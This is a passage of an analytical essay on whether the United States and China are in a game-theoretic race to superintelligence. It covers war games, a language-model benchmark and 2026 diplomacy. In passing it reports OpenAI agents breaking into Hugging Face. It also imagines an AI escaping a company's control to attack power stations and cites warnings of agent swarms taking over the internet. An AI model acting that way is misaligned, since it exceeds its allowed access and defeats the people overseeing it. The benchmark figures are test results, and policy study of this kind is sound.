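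The payoffs in a perceptual dilemma are those of a stag hunt, but neither side knows it. Suppose both states have T = 3, R = 4, P = 2 and S = 0, and each wrongly believes that the other's T is 6. Each therefore expects the other to race whatever it does itself, so it races too. Both get 2 instead of 4, as in a prisoner's dilemma. An outsider who saw only what they built could not tell which of the two games they were playing.

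Better satellites could correct the miscount behind the supposed missile gap, but in a perceptual dilemma states misjudge each other's motives. An accurate count of a rival's missiles or data centres might even reinforce that mistake, since the rival really is racing.

A state might correct the mistake by cooperating first. Plous tested this in a laboratory arms race, described in a second article (1987) with the same title as the 1985 one. Some players faced an opponent that matched their choices, while others faced one that cooperated unconditionally for a time before matching. The generous opening drew more cooperation in a perceptual dilemma than in a prisoner's dilemma. This makes sense, because a player in a prisoner's dilemma gains by exploiting a generous opponent, whereas a player in a perceptual dilemma may realise that the opponent was never a threat. A government, however, has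 to make the generous opening before it knows which game it is in.

There are good reasons to doubt what politicians tell researchers about their preferences. A senator would have sounded like an aggressor if he said that the United States should arm while the Soviet Union disarmed, but he could praise mutual restraint without giving anything up. The Soviet answers came from stand-ins, and public declarations are partly propaganda. Australian and Israeli legislators had less reason to flatter Moscow or Washington, but they were guessing at the superpowers' preferences.

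Even a sincere ranking does not show how strongly someone prefers one outcome to another. A senator might rank mutual restraint first and still demand near-certainty that Moscow would comply. Senators' individual preferences also do not amount to a national preference.

The behaviour of the two governments partly supports Plous. Soviet officials who broke the ban on biological weapons reportedly assumed that the Americans were breaking it too. But a government that wanted an advantage would also find that assumption convenient. The surveys give more reason to doubt that mutual racing proves a wish to dominate than to conclude that neither government had one.

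### Acting out an AI race

Between September 2020 and July 2024, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues ran 43 sessions of a role-playing exercise called Intelligence Rising, described in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024). Four teams play the United States, China and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. In each turn, which represents two years, a team devises up to two policy actions and divides its research effort among lines of AI work, including safety. All teams commit to their choices before seeing the others', and a team may keep its choices secret.

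A facilitator decides what happens next, often with the help of dice. The most advanced systems in the game are "radically transformative AI", which could change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team deploys one, another roll of the dice determines whether it is safe.

In only a few games did the teams agree to slow development or to develop the technology jointly. When they did, the facilitator could ask each team in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with strong research capacity chose to defect. In almost every game, the facilitator offered the team about to deploy its AI the option of delaying because of safety concerns, but no team ever accepted.

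Racing did not reliably produce a single winner either. Several teams often finished on the same turn, and in quite a few games the runner-up attacked the leader to stop it from deploying. In about a third of the more recent games, China seized Taiwan's chip factories. The facilitators attribute the better outcomes in some games to early coordination between states and to decisions to pause before AI became too capable.

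Gruetzemacher and colleagues mostly use words such as "few" and "often" to describe how frequently things happened. They relied on their memories and on forms they had filled in after 17 of the 43 games. They also designed and ran the game, and they acknowledge that they may have pushed the story in particular directions.

Some of the outcomes follow from the rules. The designers arranged for companies to race ahead unless governments acted early, and set AI progress faster than they expected, although they later found the faster pace more accurate. They wanted to teach players about catastrophic risk, which a calmer game would do less well. The 43 games took almost 200 hours, or less than five hours each on average. Players presumably knew that the game would be over by the end of the session, and on the last turn they had no future dealings to protect. The late defections may therefore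 be due as much to players knowing the game was about to end as to AI.

The players were also unusual. At least 39 games included people who worked in AI development or governance, or were training to do so, and five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI. Even these players never delayed deployment, perhaps partly because a player who delayed could miss the end of the story. Most players were American or European, so their portrayal of China as more consistent about safety than the United States reflects how Westerners imagine Beijing, which may be quite different from how Beijing would behave.

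### Language models as players

*GT-HarmBench* uses language models in place of human players. Another language model wrote its 1,535 short scenarios from a catalogue of AI risks. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons or accelerate their development, while a rival faces the same choice. Claude Opus 4.5 chose limits and Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate.

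Each model played once against a copy of itself. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the two sides reached the best combined outcome, which is mutual restraint in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98 | 70 | 92 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84 | 84 | 87 |
| GPT-4o | 79 | 72 | 88 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77 | 79 | 71 |
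| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 75 | 72 | 90 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 66 | 39 | 89 |
| GPT-5.2 | 59 | 31 | 91 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 49 | 64 | 66 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44 | 55 | 89 |
| Qwen3 8B | 27 | 85 | 36 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18 | 85 | 91 |
| Qwen3 30B | 13 | 38 | 44 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9 | 31 | 79 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8 | 26 | 87 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2 | 20 | 54 |

All the models faced the same scenarios, so the large differences in their results come from the models, not the games. Game theory predicts some results badly. For example, GPT-5.2 reached mutual restraint more often in the prisoner's dilemma, where racing is the dominant strategy, than in the stag hunt, where restraint is an equilibrium.

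Wording also affected the models' choices. When the researchers removed the story from the prisoner's dilemmas and left only the payoffs, the models raced about 91% of the time on average. The researchers also added institutions to the scenarios. A trusted mediator who privately recommended an action to each side raised the share of good outcomes by 31 percentage points. Messages and binding contracts helped less, and in games of chicken they made outcomes worse. Models that learned that the other side would back down often pressed on, and head-on collisions rose from 6% of cases to 26% with messages and 38% with contracts.

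These results come from tests of language models, so they bear on states only if leaders take advice from such models or let them make decisions. In that case, a government's policy could depend on which model its officials consulted and whether they described the problem as a story or as a table of payoffs. The results also date quickly, because all 15 models came out in 2024 or 2025 and companies have since released much more capable ones.

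### Stakes, participants and realism

| Design | Who chooses | What they stand to lose | How it differs from a real race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory games | Volunteers, often students | Small sums of money | Players know the payoffs and can start again |
| Plous's surveys | Senators, foreign legislators and Soviet stand-ins | Perhaps some reputation | Nobody has to act on an answer |
| Intelligence Rising | Mostly people with an interest in AI | A game | Facilitators shape events, and the end is near |
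| *GT-HarmBench* | Language models | Nothing | One choice, with no time to respond |

The laboratory games are the best evidence of how payoffs and information affect behaviour, because experimenters can vary one thing at a time. But they are a poor guide to how often governments would hold back, because a student who trusts a stranger with a few dollars might still refuse, as president, to trust a rival with the country's independence.

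Higher stakes could also make leaders more careful, because a race to superintelligence might destroy both sides. The repeated prisoner's dilemmas leave out this danger. Intelligence Rising includes it, and its players accepted the risk, but they knew that nobody would die. In *GT-HarmBench*, the models reached the best combined outcome in 77% of cases in chicken, where mutual racing is catastrophic, and in 47% of cases in the prisoner's dilemma.

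## What the United States and China are doing

The United States and China have the most advanced AI industries, so their conduct is the closest thing to direct evidence of whether states will race to superintelligence. It would point to a race if either government named superintelligence as its goal, directed the work itself, sped up when its rival did, or refused limits that its rival accepted.

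The first three reveal little about the underlying game, since racing is the best reply to a racing rival in a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt and deadlock. Refusing limits reveals more, because a government that rejected a mutual halt it expected its rival to keep would show that it preferred a race. Neither government has had to make that choice, because neither has publicly offered the other a halt.

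### American policy

The Trump administration called its AI Action Plan of July 2025 *Winning the Race*. The plan promised fewer regulations, faster construction of data centres and power plants, and exports of American AI to allies. It aimed to make the United States the world leader in AI generally, but did not make superintelligence a goal.

Officials have since described the stakes in more extreme terms. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who handles much of the AI diplomacy with China, warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). In November President Trump changed his September slogan to "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*).

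The Trump administration now calls all artificial intelligence "super intelligence", or "SI". When Trump says he wants to win at SI, he may mean only that he wants American AI to stay ahead of Chinese AI. The new name makes it harder to tell whether the government has adopted superintelligence, in the stricter sense, as a goal.

The United States is also trying to slow China down. The most advanced AI chip Chinese companies can buy under licence is Nvidia's second-tier H200. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions, which now also cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

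Export controls could be part of a race or a preparation for slowing down. They improve America's chances of winning, but a longer lead would also let American companies spend more time on safety. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, supports them for the second reason. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. If that lead is six months, as Scher and colleagues estimated, and American companies drop to half speed while Chinese ones stay at full speed, the lead will last a year.

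Bessent wants the United States to keep its lead and proposes no slowdown. He says attackers are using Chinese models and that better American models are the best defence. Yet his government licenses Nvidia's H200 chips for sale to China, which is odd if nothing else would matter after losing the race. It presumably also cares about Nvidia's sales, or hopes to keep Chinese companies dependent on American chips.

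### Chinese policy

China's 2017 national AI plan aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 aims to spread AI through industry, public services and daily life. Neither makes superintelligence a national goal, although some Chinese companies have that goal, including Alibaba, which has a roadmap for reaching it.

Beijing supports faster AI development to raise industrial productivity and backs companies such as Huawei, Tencent and DeepSeek, according to the Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg's *Китай отговори* (2026). The government also regulates AI strictly at home. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, has warned that misuse of AI could threaten political security, ideological stability and critical infrastructure. These fears are mostly about what people might do with AI, so they give Beijing more reason to control its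 companies than to stop them building more capable systems.

Bessent says China is ordering few H200s because it is trying to develop its own chips, which he thinks are probably many years behind. If he is right, China is giving up computing power now to gain independence later. A government that expected superintelligence to decide everything within a year or two would be unlikely to do that. But Chinese buyers may have other reasons, such as fear that Washington will cut them off again.

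China also promotes open-source AI abroad, and many of its companies let anyone download their models. This helps China win users and influence, but it is a poor strategy for a race in which the first to succeed takes everything. However, Beijing has announced draft export controls that could signal a shift away from open models, according to a CNAS commentary. Keeping its best models secret would be stronger evidence of a race than anything in its published plans.

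China's response to Amodei's essay could be read as a refusal to slow down. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. The state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China’s AI development* (2026).

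But Amodei had proposed a slowdown together with continued restrictions on chips for China, so that America would keep its lead. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to computing power. If China valued a race at 2, an equal halt at 4 and a halt that left it permanently behind at 1, it would reject Amodei's terms but accept equal ones. An outsider who saw only the rejection might wrongly conclude that China preferred a race to any restraint.

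### How much of the race is rhetoric

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argues that the race between the United States and China is largely rhetoric. The official plans partly support this, since they are about economic and technological leadership rather than superintelligence.

Paul Scharre made a narrower objection to the term "arms race" in his 2021 CNAS paper. He accepted that countries might be in a technology race to adopt AI across their economies, and he used Europe's industrialisation to show how much such a race can matter. In 1790 Europe had about a quarter of the world's manufacturing output and China about a third. By 1900 Europe had 62% and China 6%. By 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80% of the world's land. A government could therefore agree with Scharre that this is not an arms race and still fear falling behind.

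Zilan Qian, a researcher at the AI policy organisation GovAI, thinks American fear has outrun the evidence. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* examines several advantages that people in Washington attribute to China:

- China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and extra power cannot make up for missing chips.
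- Some prominent researchers have returned to China, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.
- China is supposed to have more data, but only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese, and companies there have little incentive to share what they collect.

Chinese models have also consistently trailed American ones on general measures of capability. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would make them comfortable with slowing down, nobody had a clear answer. A government that always needs a larger lead than it has to feel safe will never slow down first.

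If Qian is right, the United States would lose less by restraining itself alone than its leaders think. In a stag hunt, correcting that mistake would mean the United States needed less trust in China before holding back. But her figures measure China's capabilities rather than its intentions, and a country that is behind can race as hard as one that is ahead. A mistaken belief can also start a real race, as the missile gap showed. Scharre warned that even the perception of a race could lead countries to cut corners on testing and deploy unsafe AI.

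People who think the race is real can point to how companies behave. In September 2026 the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to copy the abilities of American models through distillation. China's Commerce Ministry said that many AI companies use the technique, and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly. Both statements are consistent with fierce commercial competition, and neither shows that a government is directing a project to build superintelligence. The evidence best supports the view that American and Chinese companies are racing to build more capable AI with their governments' help, but that neither government has publicly committed itself to being first to superintelligence.

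### Talks between the two governments

The two governments held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the agreement in their written accounts of the meeting, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*.

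At their Beijing summit in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety. Bessent said that month that he did not think there would be talks if China were leading, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) quotes former officials who said the talks could give Washington insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. A government may therefore attend the talks partly to compete better, so its attendance is weak evidence that it wants restraint.

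At their White House summit in September, the two presidents agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. Stan (2026) noted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define what counts as an incident. Bessent said later talks might cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups.

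Such a channel could stop an accident from turning into a crisis. If an AI system escaped an American company's control and attacked Chinese power stations, Washington could explain what had happened before Beijing concluded that the attack was deliberate. In laboratory experiments with repeated games, learning which losses were accidental helped players keep cooperating. But a government can report accidents without slowing the work that causes them.

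The two governments also disagree about where the dialogue should lead. Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Guo said China was ready to continue the exchanges but wanted the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026). The White House said both countries had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but Guo called the talks a dialogue on artificial intelligence.

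In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He warned against "illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing tests could make both countries' AI safer without requiring either to give up its place in a race.

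### What happened in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. This would go well beyond the 2024 agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons.

It is unclear how firm the agreement is. According to VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, it did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that China's foreign ministry said the two countries should keep AI under human control but mentioned no limits on military systems. The Czech article also asks whether a commander would have to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole. Neither government has explained how it would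 check that the other was complying.

Even a detailed version of the agreement would not slow AI development. Bessent said that it had "nothing to do with competition". A state could build superintelligence as fast as possible and still require a general to approve each major attack. Seven weeks earlier, Pete Hegseth, Trump's secretary of war, had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the American military's use of AI and drones.

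Trump's own comments that month were mixed. In Shenzhen he said the United States opposed "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence. After the summit he said he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together, but not if regulation destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI. The dispute over chips remained unsettled, and just before the meeting China's Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures against the new American controls, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

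None of the 2026 agreements limits how capable an AI either country may build, how much computing power it may use, or how fast it may develop the technology. They may reduce the risk of misunderstanding and give officials practice in dealing with each other, which could make a later bargain easier.

### Companies that held back

AI companies have done more than either government to slow down. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In August OpenAI said it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. In September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training again and would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards. Anthropic also suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer.

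These pauses show that a leading developer can stop for at least a few weeks without any agreement. They are weaker evidence that a developer would willingly give up a lead, because OpenAI was responding to failures of its own systems and might have lost more by continuing than by stopping.

There is no clear evidence that rivals sped up in response to OpenAI's pauses, though outsiders might not have noticed if they had, given the detection lag. The models that competitors released that autumn are weak evidence either way, because the companies had probably begun training them before OpenAI paused. The pauses are also weak evidence about rivalry between states, since OpenAI's closest competitors are American.

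In his essay Amodei went further and called for the whole industry to slow down. He warned that within six to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet. NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* reports that he proposed independent safety evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between developers and wider international cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who founded xAI, backed him. Some of this support may be self-interested, since leaders of large companies might like rules that smaller competitors would struggle to meet.

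Trump played down calls for his government to slow AI development, even though the heads of several AI companies were asking for restraint. Some members of Congress want to go much further than the companies. In November Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

The administration has instead sought voluntary commitments. On 3 December officials met Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), which quoted a White House statement. They also agreed to publish a timeline for technical controls that would stop models getting into computer systems in unexpected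 ways. These commitments set no limit on how capable a model can be, though auditors might find a reason to stop a project.

### Which game each government appears to see

Trump talks about winning and losing, and rarely about what both countries would have if neither raced. The British memorandum that Jervis criticised also left this out. Trump has dismissed claims that AI could take over the world, and he calls the technology "almost completely good". If he believes this, he sees little shared danger in racing and a large loss in stopping, so he would probably prefer mutual racing to a mutual halt, as in the game called deadlock. Bessent's interest in agents that nobody can control suggests that parts of the administration take the shared danger more seriously, but not enough to propose a limit.

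China's position is harder to read. Its calls for cooperation would fit a stag hunt, but a country that is behind might also make them because it wants rules to restrain the leading country, or easier access to chips. Its support for AI in industry suggests it would refuse a broad halt in AI development. It could accept a halt limited to superintelligence, since less capable systems can provide much of what it wants from AI.

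Public statements can do little to settle these questions, because a government may say the same thing in different games. Suppose a government would call for cooperation 90% of the time in a stag hunt, and 80% of the time in a prisoner's dilemma, to look reasonable. An observer who first thought the two games equally likely should put the chance of a stag hunt at only 53% after hearing such a call. An American president who would accept a mutual halt might also insist that he would never slow down, in the hope of getting better terms.

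Actions that require a sacrifice are more informative. If 30% of governments in a stag hunt would let foreign inspectors into their largest data centres, but only 3% of those in a prisoner's dilemma would, then seeing a government admit inspectors would raise the observer's estimate that it is in a stag hunt from 50% to 91%. The United States could also offer to relax its chip controls in return for verified limits on training. China's response would show whether it objects to slowing down or only to staying behind.
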